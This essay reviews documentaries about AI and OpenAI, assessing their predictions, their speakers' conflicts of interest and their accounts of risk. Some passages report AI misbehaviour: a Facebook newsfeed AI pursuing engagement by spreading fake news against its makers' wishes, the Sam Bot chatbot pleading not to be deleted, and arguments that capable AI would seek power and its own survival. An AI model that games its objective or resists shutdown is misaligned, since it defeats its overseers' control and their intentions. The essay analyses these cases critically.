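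Some of the best evidence for the argument comes later, in the Facebook passage. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, explains that the newsfeed's AI had the task of keeping users engaged. It succeeded, partly by spreading fake news that Facebook's engineers disliked and found hard to remove. Here a real system reached its stated goal at the expense of what its makers wanted, as in Russell's example about cancer. Paine could have connected the two with a single cut, but he uses the scene to introduce Cambridge Analytica.

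The line about the dictator also combines two dangers. Musk begins with a company or small group that uses superintelligence to take over the world, and ends with an AI that rules by itself and never dies. He prefers "democratized AI". Sharing AI more widely might help against a greedy company, but not against an AI that nobody could control.

Nobody in the film argues against any of this. In 2015, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI group Google Brain, had compared fear of evil killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He speaks eight times in the film, mostly about neural networks and cats, and never about this question. GeekWire referred its readers to Oren Etzioni, another sceptical AI researcher, for a different view. Paine could have included that view and still made an alarming film.

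The film-makers were less certain than their film suggests. Thaddeus Wadleigh, the cinematographer, told Messenger Mountain News that the crew had expected it to be easier to show what advanced AI would look like. After two and a half years of shooting, they did not know how long advanced AI would take or what form it would have.

### Three predictions, eight years later

**David Ferrucci was right about when computers would understand language but wrong about the method.** Ferrucci led the development of Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In the film he says that within three to five years, or between 2021 and 2023 counting from the premiere, a computer would learn by itself how to understand, much as the human mind does. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could explain a passage or follow an instruction it had never seen.

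People still disagree about whether such systems really understand, but what they can do is now very strong evidence that they do. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. That score was enough for a gold medal.

Ferrucci's forecast came true, surprisingly, through an approach he thought inadequate. He complains in the film that most language AI only looks at how words appear among other words and does not build logical models of the world, yet developers train today's language models largely by having them predict the next word. He was also wrong, or at least premature, about the likeness to the human mind, since these models do most of their learning before anyone uses them.

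James Barrat, who wrote a book on AI and human extinction, says that the four million professional drivers in the United States will soon be unemployed. His prediction was premature. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2 million heavy-truck drivers in 2018 and 2.2 million in 2024, and it expects the number to keep growing until 2034.

Driverless vehicles now operate commercially. Waymo, Google's sister company, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 driverless rides a week, and another company, Aurora, began driverless truck deliveries in Texas in 2025. If a full-time taxi driver makes about 100 trips a week, Waymo's rides equal the work of roughly 4,000 drivers, a thousandth of Barrat's total. He may still be right that driving jobs will decline, but it was a mistake to give up truck driving in 2018 on his advice.

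Barrat also says seven million people do data entry and will lose their jobs. The Bureau counted fewer than 200,000 data entry keyers at the time, so his figure must include a much wider group of office workers.

Andrew Ng's prediction about radiology has been right so far, because he claimed so little. He says that a 40-year career spent "just reading images", which would end in about 2058, could be a challenge for new graduates. Geoffrey Hinton had been much bolder in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. According to Deena Mousa's 2025 article in *Works in Progress*, American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, and average pay was about $520,000.

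Ng's "just" matters because radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors and decide which scans to do. AI is changing the part of the job that he described. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, published by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists working with AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. Interim results showed a 44% cut in image-reading work. But Paine places Ng's remark at the end of a list of disappearing careers, where viewers could easily hear it as a warning not to study radiology at all, which would have been bad advice.

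Musk makes a bolder forecast than any of these. He says "We have five years," which Flick Filosopher's reviewer took to mean the time left before AI escapes our control. If so, he was wrong, since 2023 passed without that happening. He may have meant the time left to prepare, because he goes on to predict only that superintelligence will arrive within his lifetime.

Musk had heard similar numbers in private. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, wrote to him that there might be a real chance of AGI in as little as four years, given the right algorithm, and that finding the algorithm could take another two to four years. OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal dispute with Musk. Sutskever also expected AI to prove a long-standing open theorem and robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. The proof took several years longer, and robotics is still unsolved.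 Well-informed people close to Musk were also too early, so the film's "five years" was not just something he said to frighten an audience.

### What the speakers had at stake

On 20 February, six weeks before the premiere, OpenAI (2018) announced that Musk would leave its board but continue to donate and give advice. It said Tesla's growing focus on AI might create a conflict of interest. Musk also had Neuralink, the brain-computer company.

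In a later, less friendly account, OpenAI says that in autumn 2017 Musk demanded a majority stake and absolute control of a planned for-profit company, and that in January 2018 he said OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged with Tesla. OpenAI wrote this while Musk was suing it, so its summary deserves some caution. But it also published a September 2017 message in which Shivon Zilis, acting as a go-between, reported that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60%. A jury rejected his lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

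This makes his last line in the film rather awkward, because he warns of a small group controlling superintelligence only months after he had apparently tried to get control of OpenAI, which hoped to build AGI. He may have believed that OpenAI would be safer under his control than under anyone else's. Paine may not have known about the negotiations, which were private.

Zilis speaks four times in the film. ROCO Films bills her as "OpenAI director", but she is not among the four board members listed in OpenAI's February 2018 announcement. She joined the board in 2020 and left in 2023. She had offered OpenAI ten hours a week as an unpaid adviser in its early days, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, a report on her testimony in Musk's lawsuit. She also worked for Musk at Tesla, Neuralink and SpaceX.

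After Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, Zilis asked him by text whether to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing", and he said yes. *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness* reports that he also told her he planned to try to recruit several of its staff to Tesla. In the film, Zilis explains that people take in information quickly but put it out very slowly, and so need better ways to interact with AI. Musk then says that AI must be "Us". A viewer who knew Zilis only as someone from OpenAI would hear independent support for his view. Nobody on screen mentions Neuralink, which was trying to solve the problem she describes.

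Other speakers also had commercial interests. Ferrucci had founded Elemental Cognition to build AI that understands what it reads, so he was also predicting his own success. Scott Phoenix, who describes Google's algorithms as technology largely from the 1980s, ran Vicarious, a start-up that promised a different approach and counted Musk among its investors. The second series of Nolan's *Westworld* began less than three weeks after the documentary's premiere.

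Vice's *'Do You Trust This Computer' Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing* criticized Paine for not questioning interviewees about their own work. Rana el Kaliouby shows schoolchildren how her company's software reads faces and mentions its use in health apps, robots and cars, but not that the company, Affectiva, was developing the technology to help advertisers. Gourley warns that AI will displace workers and transform war. The first customers of his company, Primer, included Walmart and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm.

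### Can a warning promote the person who gives it?

A warning that AI may take over the world can help anyone raising money to build it, because it implies that the technology is extremely powerful. This is so even if the warning is true and sincere. Musk went further and offered remedies. He said that people should merge with AI, which was Neuralink's business, and that AI should be "democratized", which was part of the case for OpenAI. He also named DeepMind, OpenAI's main rival, as the danger.

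The best reply is that Musk had feared AI for years and had said so openly. In January 2015 he announced a $10 million donation for research on keeping AI beneficial, according to Messenger Mountain News. That was before OpenAI existed and before he announced Neuralink, so he may have started the companies because of this fear. Brown notes that in November 2017 Musk publicly called for regulation of AI, which could have restricted Tesla as well. His business interests were also public. Brown's article about the free streaming that Musk paid for discusses Tesla and Neuralink, and ITPro's February 2018 report on his departure from OpenAI's board mentioned his fear of AI and his hope of melding with it.

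Musk's private emails are better evidence of his sincerity than his public statements, because he had no audience to impress. In February 2016 he told Sutskever that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" was rising every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years. But he also wanted to win the race he feared. In the same email, he called DeepMind a competitor and advised hiring the best people urgently.

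Musk probably believed what he said in the film and also stood to gain from it. Even if he was sincere, Paine needed to tell viewers about his interests. He could have done so with one question about Neuralink, which Musk would probably have been happy to answer.

### What reviewers thought

Of the 13 reviews collected by Rotten Tomatoes, 69% were favourable, a much cooler reception than *AlphaGo* had. The New York Times found the film "sleek and engaging". The Hollywood Reporter thought it more thoughtful than some earlier films on the subject and especially liked Nolan, according to extracts on Telescope Film. Film Threat found everyone in it credible and praised it because it "effectively plants the seeds of paranoia". The Los Angeles Times wanted more depth but called it a lively introduction to probably the most important public issue of the time.

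The Verge's reviewer found the film easy to watch but "more misleading than informative". Flick Filosopher's reviewer thought Paine had mixed up two problems, machines that surpass us and people who abuse data. The count of turns supports this complaint, since the second problem gets more time but the film ends on the first. In The Village Voice's *Elon Musk and Others Ask, "Do You Trust This Computer?"*, the reviewer regretted that the film doesn't discuss Silicon Valley's lack of diversity, or an economy that often puts the preferences of "tech titans like Musk" before ethics.

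Vice's reviewer asked why people who build AI should talk about its future as if they were forecasting the weather. The film ends with a caption about an industry with almost no regulations, but Paine interviewed many of that industry's leaders and does not show them explaining what rules they would accept. This seems to me the strongest objection. An answer from Gourley or Musk in 2018 would be more useful today than most of the film's predictions.

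Nonfics expected the film to be mostly obsolete within months. Seven years later, Cybercrime Magazine's *Movie Review* (2025) recommended it as "way ahead of [Paine's] time". Both assessments are partly right. Watson and the Baxter factory robot, which Barrat presents as a rival to human workers, now look dated. Baxter's manufacturer closed six months after the premiere. The film's questions about jobs, weapons and control remain much more relevant.

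## OpenAI on film: cooperation, refusal and substitutes

OpenAI has a film like *AlphaGo*, though few people remember it. In *Artificial Gamer* (2021), Chad Herschberger follows the engineers behind a program that beat the world champions at a popular video game. But no documentary has come out of OpenAI about the events that made it famous. The company released ChatGPT in November 2022 without much ceremony, and there was no scheduled contest that a film crew could have planned around. A year later, its board fired Sam Altman on a video call. DeepMind let Kohs film for years, so he was already there when the protein work succeeded. OpenAI does not seem to have made such an arrangement with anyone, and film-makers who wanted to cover its later history have had to rely on old interviews, a chatbot and actors.

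### *Artificial Gamer*

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero, chosen from more than 100 with different abilities, and can see only the parts of the map near their team's units. A game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made roughly 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go.

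As Vaughn (2021), in *Film Review*, describes, Herschberger begins in 2017 at The International, the game's world championship, where an earlier OpenAI program beat top players one against one. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, then gave his colleagues a year to build a full team. They were ready for the 2018 tournament but lost both their matches, to the professionals of paiN Gaming and to Big God, a line-up of Chinese veterans. In April 2019, at an event that OpenAI organised itself, the program played OG, the reigning champions, and won 2–0. The second game took only 20 minutes, according to Ramadani, in *OpenAI next TI champions?*

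The program learned by playing against itself, facing its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. As in DeepMind's Atari work, the training used reinforcement learning, and the program received rewards for winning and for smaller successes such as collecting resources. By April 2019 it had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota.

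OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement since the 2018 defeats to eight times as much training. Its researchers had expected to need cleverer algorithms and were surprised that they mostly needed scale. OpenAI later also had great success with language models by making them much larger, so the Dota project looks more important now than it did when the film came out, a year before ChatGPT.

In the match it won, OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the rules excluded a few items. It also received everything its team could see at once, as a list of numbers, an advantage much like the one AlphaStar had in its ten wins. After the match, OpenAI let the public try to beat its program, which DeepMind never did with AlphaGo. Over four days, OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games, but it won about 99% of the rest. Twenty-nine teams beat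 it at least once.

Herschberger told Science & Film that OpenAI was "very eager to get the word out" about the project. Most of the people on screen gave him at least 90 minutes. When OpenAI announced the match against OG, it said it hoped the event would help people "better internalize AI progress", and a documentary could help with that too. Herschberger still included the program's failures. He said a conversation near the end of the film is about how the machine lost and its inability to apply what it had learned to an unfamiliar situation.

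The film seems to have made the project look tidier than it was. When the Computer History Museum in California screened it in March 2022, Susan Zhang, who had worked on the program and had since moved to Meta, remembered the work as much more chaotic. She had found a bug on the day of the finals and tried to fix it until the last second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Playing Games With AI* (2022). The engineers listed all the code they had to combine on a whiteboard they called "the merge of doom". Her colleague David Farhi said the team had been bad at predicting what would be easy and what would be hard. A viewer could easily come away thinking that OpenAI understood its program better than it did, though neither Zhang nor Farhi accused Herschberger of concealing anything, and any director who cuts months of work to 92 minutes will lose some of the muddle.

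Several things probably explain why so few people remember the film. Vaughn thought it would confuse people who don't play games. Anderson (2021), in *Club Dota*, found it "somewhat inconsequential" and noted that Dota 2 looks like a normal fighting game on screen, which hides its complexity. Film Threat's reviewer loved the film, but recommended it to fans of gaming websites. Kohs had the same difficulty with Go, but he could show Lee Sedol's face. Herschberger had no single opponent to follow, and according to Ramadani, OG looked as if they were having fun while they lost. No move from the match became famous either.

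The film's release did not help it reach a wide audience. Two and a half years after the match, it had a preview through an esports broadcaster, Beyond the Summit, and then went to virtual cinemas and a few physical ones. OpenAI had stopped entering the program in competitions immediately after it won, and doesn't seem to have promoted the film as Google promoted *The Thinking Game*.

### Ilya Sutskever before and after the board crisis

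Between 2016 and 2019, Tonje Hessen Schei filmed several conversations with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who led the company's research. He is one of many experts in her documentary *iHuman* (2019), much of which is about surveillance and power. In 2023, The Guardian published *Ilya*, a short film made from the same interviews.

The Guardian's description of the short, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, says that Sutskever was developing "the chat language model" behind ChatGPT when Hessen Schei filmed him. This is a stretch, because OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018, about halfway through the filming, and released ChatGPT three years after the last interview. The description made old interviews sound like a report on ChatGPT, which was widely used in 2023.

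On film, Sutskever says he expects AI to cure diseases and end poverty, but also to make possible "infinitely stable dictatorships". He compares the likely relationship between AGI and people to the one between people and animals: we are fond of animals, but we don't ask their permission before we build a motorway. He worries that laboratories racing each other will have less time to make sure their systems care about people. Musk uses very similar images, an anthill and an immortal dictator, in *Do You Trust This Computer?* The two men co-founded OpenAI, where these ideas probably circulated, so Sutskever's remarks should not count as independent support for Musk's.

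The short came out on 2 November 2023. Fifteen days later OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications" (Davis, 2025, *Here's Who's Portraying the Tech CEO (and His Nemesis, Elon Musk)*). About 95% of the staff threatened in a letter to leave unless Altman returned. Sutskever changed sides within days and signed it, and the company reinstated Altman.

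In the first half of November, viewers of the short saw the chief scientist of a very successful company thinking aloud about the distant future. After the firing, the same words sounded like a motive. He feared a careless race and had just tried to remove the person leading it, so viewers could suspect that he had seen something frightening in the laboratory. People began to ask "What did Ilya see?", a question that Manning, a publisher of technical books, treats in a chapter summary as a symbol of the uncertainty around advanced AI. Viewers gained another reason to take his warnings literally when *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reported that he had planned a shelter for the day when machines became cleverer than people.

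The interviews can't support this reading on their own, because Hessen Schei recorded them at least four years before the crisis. They do show that Sutskever didn't invent his fears to justify the firing. His October 2025 testimony in Musk's lawsuit is much better evidence of his reasons. He testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the board's independent members, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever could have made these accusations without having seen any alarming new system. His fears about AGI may have made Altman's honesty seem more important to him, but viewers can't learn that from the film.

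### A synthetic Sam Altman

Adam Bhala Lough, a director and screenwriter, became interested in AI during the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, when he feared that studios would use it to write first drafts. According to SXSW, the comedian Kevin Hart's company Hartbeat made Lough's film with Vox Media Studios, and it drew on reporting from *New York Magazine*. Lough had promised studios an interview with Altman and had Altman's personal phone number.

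Altman never answered Lough's requests, though he did not explicitly refuse them. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *A filmmaker deepfaked Sam Altman for his movie about AI* that Lough was escorted off the grounds when he went to OpenAI's San Francisco offices to ask in person. Liedtke (2026) writes in *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk* that OpenAI did not respond when the Associated Press asked why Altman had ignored the requests. Altman did give an interview for *The AI Doc*, so he was not avoiding documentaries altogether. Lough told anlen and Cizek that his original film centered on whether Altman was a hero or a villain. A chief executive might reasonably prefer to be one of 40 speakers in a different film, but we don't know what Altman thought or whether he read the messages.

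Lough took his solution from OpenAI's own conduct. In May 2024 the company launched a ChatGPT voice that sounded very much like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had turned down its request to use her voice. OpenAI said the voice belonged to a different professional actress, but withdrew it. Lough told Nolan, "He [Altman] did this to her, so I'm going to do it to him."

No American company would make the deepfake, and none told Lough why. Gralla, in *Film Review*, thinks it is obvious that they feared Altman's power, but their lawyers may simply have advised them not to copy a stranger's face. Lough went to India, where the deepfake artist Devi Singh Jadoun took the job.

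Lough called the imitation Sam Bot. An actor played Altman, and software put Altman's features over the actor's face. For the conversation, Jadoun's team built a chatbot from a language model, fed it years of Altman's interviews and blog posts, and gave it a clone of his voice. Lough was disappointed with the face, which looked to him like a video game character, but thought the voice and the answers were excellent.

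Lawyers warn Lough on camera that he may be violating Altman's right of publicity, which is a person's right to control the commercial use of their name, face and voice. Lough answered that Altman is a public figure, that the film is partly a parody, and that nobody watching could mistake Sam Bot for the real man. These points are sensible, and the last matters most ethically, because deepfakes usually do harm by deceiving people. His argument from Johansson is weaker, because even if OpenAI wronged her, her complaint against the company would not give a film-maker permission to copy Altman.

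Under pressure from the producers, who were less confident than he was, Lough sent the chatbot to Altman through the journalist Kara Swisher. He doesn't know what happened to it. According to Small (2026), in *Sam Altman Ignored His Interview Requests, So This Filmmaker Created a Deepfake*, the lawyers also ended an experiment in which Sam Bot directed part of the film, because nobody can copyright work made by AI.

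Some of this drama may be less spontaneous than it looks. In *Deepfaking Sam Altman AI Film Review*, Zoller Seitz doubts that an experienced director and his colleagues failed to foresee the legal problem, and points out that the lawyers presumably signed releases to appear. He prefers to call the film a hybrid of fiction and non-fiction. In *An Interview with (the Real) Adam Bhala Lough* (Pearlman, 2026), Lough called it a comedy. A comedy can exaggerate, so viewers have to be more careful about treating its scenes as evidence.

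This applies above all to the scenes in which Sam Bot begs Lough not to delete it. Liedtke presents them as showing AI's penchant for manipulation and self-preservation. But Jadoun had programmed the chatbot to be friendly to Lough, and language models are trained on human writing, which includes many stories about machines that don't want to die. A plea for mercy is an obvious continuation when a user says he is thinking of switching the chatbot off. The scenes are better evidence about Lough, who knew all this and still became attached to Sam Bot. He compared losing it to his son's grief for a dead hamster.

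Viewers learn almost nothing about Altman, and Lough says he didn't either. He had hoped for "some real answers", because the chatbot had absorbed so much of what Altman had said in public. But a language model can repeat an opinion Altman once expressed or make up a plausible new one, and it will sound the same either way. A viewer would have to search the original interviews to find out which it was, and then the chatbot would be unnecessary. Lough has since come to see Altman as more of a villain, but he bases this on news about OpenAI's business and the Johansson affair.

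Gralla compares the film to *Roger & Me* (1989), in which Michael Moore tries and fails to interview the head of General Motors. Moore's failure mattered less because he also filmed what the company's factory closures had done to the people of Flint, Michigan. Lough could have interviewed former OpenAI employees about Altman, or people whose work OpenAI's products had changed, but he spent most of the film with the substitute.

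### A drama about the board crisis

Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* is a scripted film about Altman's firing and return, with Andrew Garfield as Altman. Amazon MGM Studios dropped the $40 million production in June 2026, when it was nearly complete, and said it would "be better served" by a different studio. A few months earlier, Amazon had announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, as Coyle (2026) reports in *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon*. Bogen (2026), in *We saw 'Artificial' before everyone else*, states as fact that executives shelved the film because of these business ties. The suspicion is natural, but only the timing and Amazon's statement are on the record, and neither establishes who made the decision or whether OpenAI asked for it. The distributor Neon bought the film, which premiered in New York in October, ahead of its Christmas release.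 Sottile (2026) reports in *Hollywood turns on big tech* that Altman has seen the trailer and thinks the film looks terrible.

Early reviews were very good, but a drama can't count as a record of what happened. Its writers have to invent what people said in private, and the audience can't tell an invented line from one taken from a court document. Actors also add expressions and pauses that viewers will read as clues to real people's motives. Bogen describes Garfield's Altman as scheming, and Sutskever as a hero who struggles almost alone against a dangerous tide. This may be close to the truth, or it may be how a screenwriter makes sense of a man who changed his mind partway through. Albergotti (2026), in *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama*, complained that the trailer turns a great start-up story into a Bond film and is less interesting than reality.

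### What cooperation and refusal do to the record

OpenAI let Herschberger film a project with likeable engineers, a clear goal and a cheering crowd. In those years Musk also left the company's board. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. In March 2019, a month before the match against OG, it set up the for-profit company that Musk and others would later fight over in court. Historians will probably care more about any of these events than about Dota. Herschberger said openly that he did not cover them, and nothing suggests that OpenAI told him not to, since it only had to give him access to one team and not bring up the others.

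OpenAI's silence has had a different effect, leaving its critics to supply the details of its story and a screenwriter to supply the rest. No film crew was present during the board crisis, so the public knows about it largely from people who left OpenAI, journalists they talked to and testimony in Musk's lawsuit. Many of these people had reasons to dislike Altman or to justify themselves, and Sutskever now runs a competing company. That doesn't make their accounts wrong, and witnesses under oath have more reason to be careful than guests in a documentary.

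OpenAI's history would be better documented if the company had let a filmmaker in during 2022, even on terms as generous to the company as those at DeepMind seem to have been. The film would probably have been flattering, and it might have left out the quarrel between Altman and the board. But it would have shown how the staff talked about ChatGPT before they knew what it would become, which nobody can reliably reconstruct now.

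*Artificial Gamer* already has a little of this value, because several of the engineers in it became important later. It features Brockman and two members of the Dota team, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who all resigned in protest on the night the board fired Altman. Pachocki replaced Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024. Herschberger's long interviews must also have produced many hours of unused material. If he kept the recordings, they may now be more useful to a historian than the film.

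## The AI Doc: what its makers and interviewees say

Sam Altman never answered Lough's messages, but he gave an interview for *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026). So did Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. None of their companies owns the film, so its directors, Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, were freer than Kohs to ask awkward questions. Several reviewers think Roher wasted the chance. Others object that a group campaigning on the dangers of AI was more involved in the film than viewers could tell.

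### How the film began

Roher won an Oscar for *Navalny* (2022), about the Russian opposition leader. At the premiere of *The AI Doc*, he said the producers had asked him to join and he had at first refused with an obscenity, Silverstein reported. They told him the subject was too important to turn down. The five producers include Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, who made the comedy *Everything Everywhere All at Once*.

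The producers may have got the idea for the film from Tristan Harris, one of its main interviewees. Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful uses of technology. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt cites a podcast on which the producers gave Harris their account of how the film began. After ChatGPT came out, they said, Harris approached them to talk about generative AI. They watched *The AI Dilemma*, his presentation on the subject, and decided to make their next project about AI.

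Roher later suggested, on a Zoom call, telling the story through the baby that he and his wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, were having. He told TheWrap that this was an impulse, not a considered proposal. On screen, however, he tells Altman that the project began when an image generator both impressed and terrified him. That may also be true, since he could have been frightened before the producers called. But a viewer sees an anxious father looking for answers, and would not guess that the producers had wanted a film about AI before he did.

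Focus Features, a distributor owned by Universal, bought the worldwide rights to the film in October 2024, long before it was finished. The film premiered at Sundance on 27 January 2026, opened in American cinemas on 27 March and was on Netflix by mid-September. A Hollywood studio therefore owns it, rather than a laboratory or a campaign group, though it is not clear who paid for the work before the purchase.

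Roher told TheWrap that a collective made the film, with up to 12 people at a time working as directors, producers and editors. He did the interviews while Tyrell shaped the material off camera. With so many people making decisions, it is hard to know whose idea any particular cut was.

The makers wanted to reach people who would not normally watch a documentary about AI. Tyrell thought many viewers would lose interest in 90 minutes of experts talking, so the team added animation, Roher's notebooks and scenes of his home life. Roher said in Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human* that an "apocaloptimist" refuses to choose between AI ending the world and saving it. He thinks the worst mistake would be to tell people they are powerless against the technology companies.

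His fear seems to have persisted. In October 2026 he told Democracy Now! that he was "really scared" and was struggling to keep what he had learned separate from the rest of his life.

### Four rounds of interviews

Roher interviews people in four rounds, and his mood changes with each one. This outline combines descriptions by two of the film's critics and one admirer, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed it in *Movie Review: The AI Doc*. Mowshowitz writes a widely read AI newsletter and thinks AI may well kill everyone.

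| Round | Some of the speakers | What they tell Roher |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Connor Leahy, Jeffrey Ladish, Tristan Harris | Machines much cleverer than people could wipe them out |
| Optimists | Peter Diamandis, Guillaume Verdon, Reid Hoffman, Daniela Amodei | AI will cure diseases and bring abundance |
| People who might make sense of both | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Karen Hao, Daniel Kokotajlo | AI already does harm, and a few companies control it |
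| Company heads | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis | They are careful, but competition and politics make it hard |

Roher is frank that he begins the second round to find people who can offer hope, because Lindy tells him she needs him to find some. Mowshowitz admires this honesty and calls the second round a quest to stop panicking, whatever the truth. The optimists mostly argue that people have always feared new technology and that it has usually made life better. That is reasonable for the average invention, but it doesn't answer the pessimists' argument that a machine able to outwit its makers would be unlike earlier inventions.

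The third round is less of a new stage than it looks. Muldowney and Bender (2026) write in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* that many of its clips come from interviews the audience has already seen. Roher seems to be learning as he goes and seeking out new people, but he and his editors have arranged finished interviews into that story. Editors often do this, but it matters more here because viewers are likely to trust his conclusion partly because of how he seems to have reached it.

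After the company heads appear, Roher shows hopeful pictures of babies as a false ending. He then urges the audience to act, and a QR code links to a website.

### How the executives were persuaded

Roher told Toronto Life that most of the executives initially said no. He gave much of the credit for changing their minds to Ted Tremper, a producer who had worked on the *Borat* sequel and who asked again after each refusal. The team also looked for anyone who knew an executive's chief of staff, or even his children's babysitter.

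Silverstein lists Elon Musk among those who declined, but Roher says Musk agreed and then dropped out at the last minute. Mark Zuckerberg refused.

Persistence explains how the requests reached the executives, but not why they accepted. They may have expected a sympathetic film, and they may have been right. Muldowney and Bender cite a *Variety* report that the public relations teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were impressed with the film. Bender takes this as a sign that the film has no credibility. The teams' approval does suggest that nothing in the film hurt the companies much, but it is weak evidence that the film favours them, because people who want to stop the companies also recommended it.

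### "I'm expecting in March"

Roher asks his interviewees whether they would have a child now. Fortune reports that Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, advises against having any more children, though Mowshowitz remembers him speaking only for himself. Most of the optimists say there has never been a better time to have a child.

About midway through the film, Altman answers, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." Silverstein heard something between a laugh and a gasp from the Sundance audience. Altman became a parent in 2025, so he probably gave the interview before March of that year, at least ten months before the premiere.

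According to TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity*, he says that children born now will never be smarter than AI, and that this unsettles him a little. When Roher asks him to promise that everything will be fine, he says, "That is impossible," though he could have given a warmer answer if he only wanted to sell his product.

Altman's plans for a family are poor evidence about the risk, though they show that he has something to lose. Someone could put the chance of catastrophe at one in five and still want a child. People have had children during wars and famines. In the same film, Amodei advises people to do whatever they would have done anyway. Mowshowitz is much more worried than Altman appears to be, yet he thinks having children is good even if humanity does not survive, because a short life is worth having.

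The question also lets Altman answer as a fellow father, when he is more important to the audience as the head of OpenAI. Viewers need to know how he decides whether to release a more powerful model, because that decision, unlike having a child, could affect everybody and not just his own family.

*The AI Doc: Your Questions Answered* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes an exchange in which Roher says he wants to hear the "steps the head honchos are going to take" to make AI safe. Altman says that a company makes a new model, tests it carefully, releases it gradually, finds out whether it is safe, and if so takes the next step. Roher looks confused. Altman adds that this is less flashy than a scientist having one brilliant idea that makes AI perfectly safe, but that he believes it is what will happen.

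This plan has two gaps. The public starts using the model before the company has finished finding out whether it is safe, and Altman says what happens if the model turns out to be safe but not what happens if it doesn't. Roher could have asked what test result would make OpenAI stop, and whether Altman alone would decide. He could also have asked Altman how not being scared fits with having signed the May 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. No reviewer who describes the interview mentions questions like these.

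Mowshowitz agrees that Roher did not grill the executives, but defends him. He argues that Roher lacks the technical knowledge for a hostile interview and that friendly questions kept the executives talking earnestly. This is a good defence of the tone, but a friendly interviewer with no technical knowledge can still ask "What would make you stop?"

Another reason Altman gives for trusting OpenAI is that it can use its lead over rivals to make AI safe. On this view, a company well ahead of the others can slow down and be careful. Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI had such a lead over Anthropic even at the time. If it did not, Altman's reasoning would count against trusting OpenAI, because a company in a close race has a reason to hurry.

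Roher was more critical after finishing the film. He told Toronto Life that Altman was the scariest of the three and that Altman's views on how companies are releasing AI were "insufficient". Viewers would have learned more if Roher had told Altman this and let him reply. Roher liked Hassabis best, partly because he is a family man, and found it harder to trust Amodei with the future, perhaps because Amodei has no children. Roher admitted that this was unfair. His reaction also shows a weakness of building the film around parenthood, since being a good father doesn't make anyone a good judge of when to release an AI model.

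### Do the pessimists get the argument right?

People who study AI risk mostly think the film presents it fairly. David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, said it would be good if everybody watched it, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI recommended it highly, according to Mowshowitz. MIRI has worked on the problem for more than twenty years and wants governments to ban the development of AI smarter than people.

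Mowshowitz found the arguments in *The AI Doc* simplified but strong. In the film, Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, explains why a capable machine would probably seek power and its own survival, a step in the argument that Paine left out of *Do You Trust This Computer?* Musk's anthill analogy from Paine's film also appears in *The AI Doc*.

The film's largest omission is an explanation of why developers can't just give a machine good goals. Mowshowitz does not remember anyone using the word "alignment", the usual name for this problem. Speakers do explain half of the reason, which is that developers grow AI models rather than program them. The other half is that nobody can tell from the billions of numbers in a trained neural network what goals, if any, it has learned.

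MIRI gives the example of a robot trained to paint a house red. The robot might have learned to want red houses, to please its owner, to enjoy moving a brush or to like bright colours. All four would result in the robot painting the house red, so the robot's owner could not tell them apart by watching. In a new situation, they might lead to very different behaviour.

This is awkward for Altman's plan. Several people in the film complain that the companies don't test enough. MIRI agrees, but thinks that even excellent testing would not make a superintelligent machine safe. Tests show how a system behaves at its present level of ability in situations the testers thought of, so they cannot reliably show how a much more capable system would behave with options nobody had tested.

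Many researchers are less pessimistic than MIRI. AI may improve gradually enough for developers to find and correct faults, and today's models follow vague instructions much better than earlier researchers feared. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Robin Hanson complained that nobody in the film makes the better arguments for thinking catastrophe unlikely. The film is therefore fairer to the pessimists' argument than to the case against it. Its optimists describe what AI could do for people if nothing goes wrong, so a viewer could easily conclude that they have no answer to the danger.

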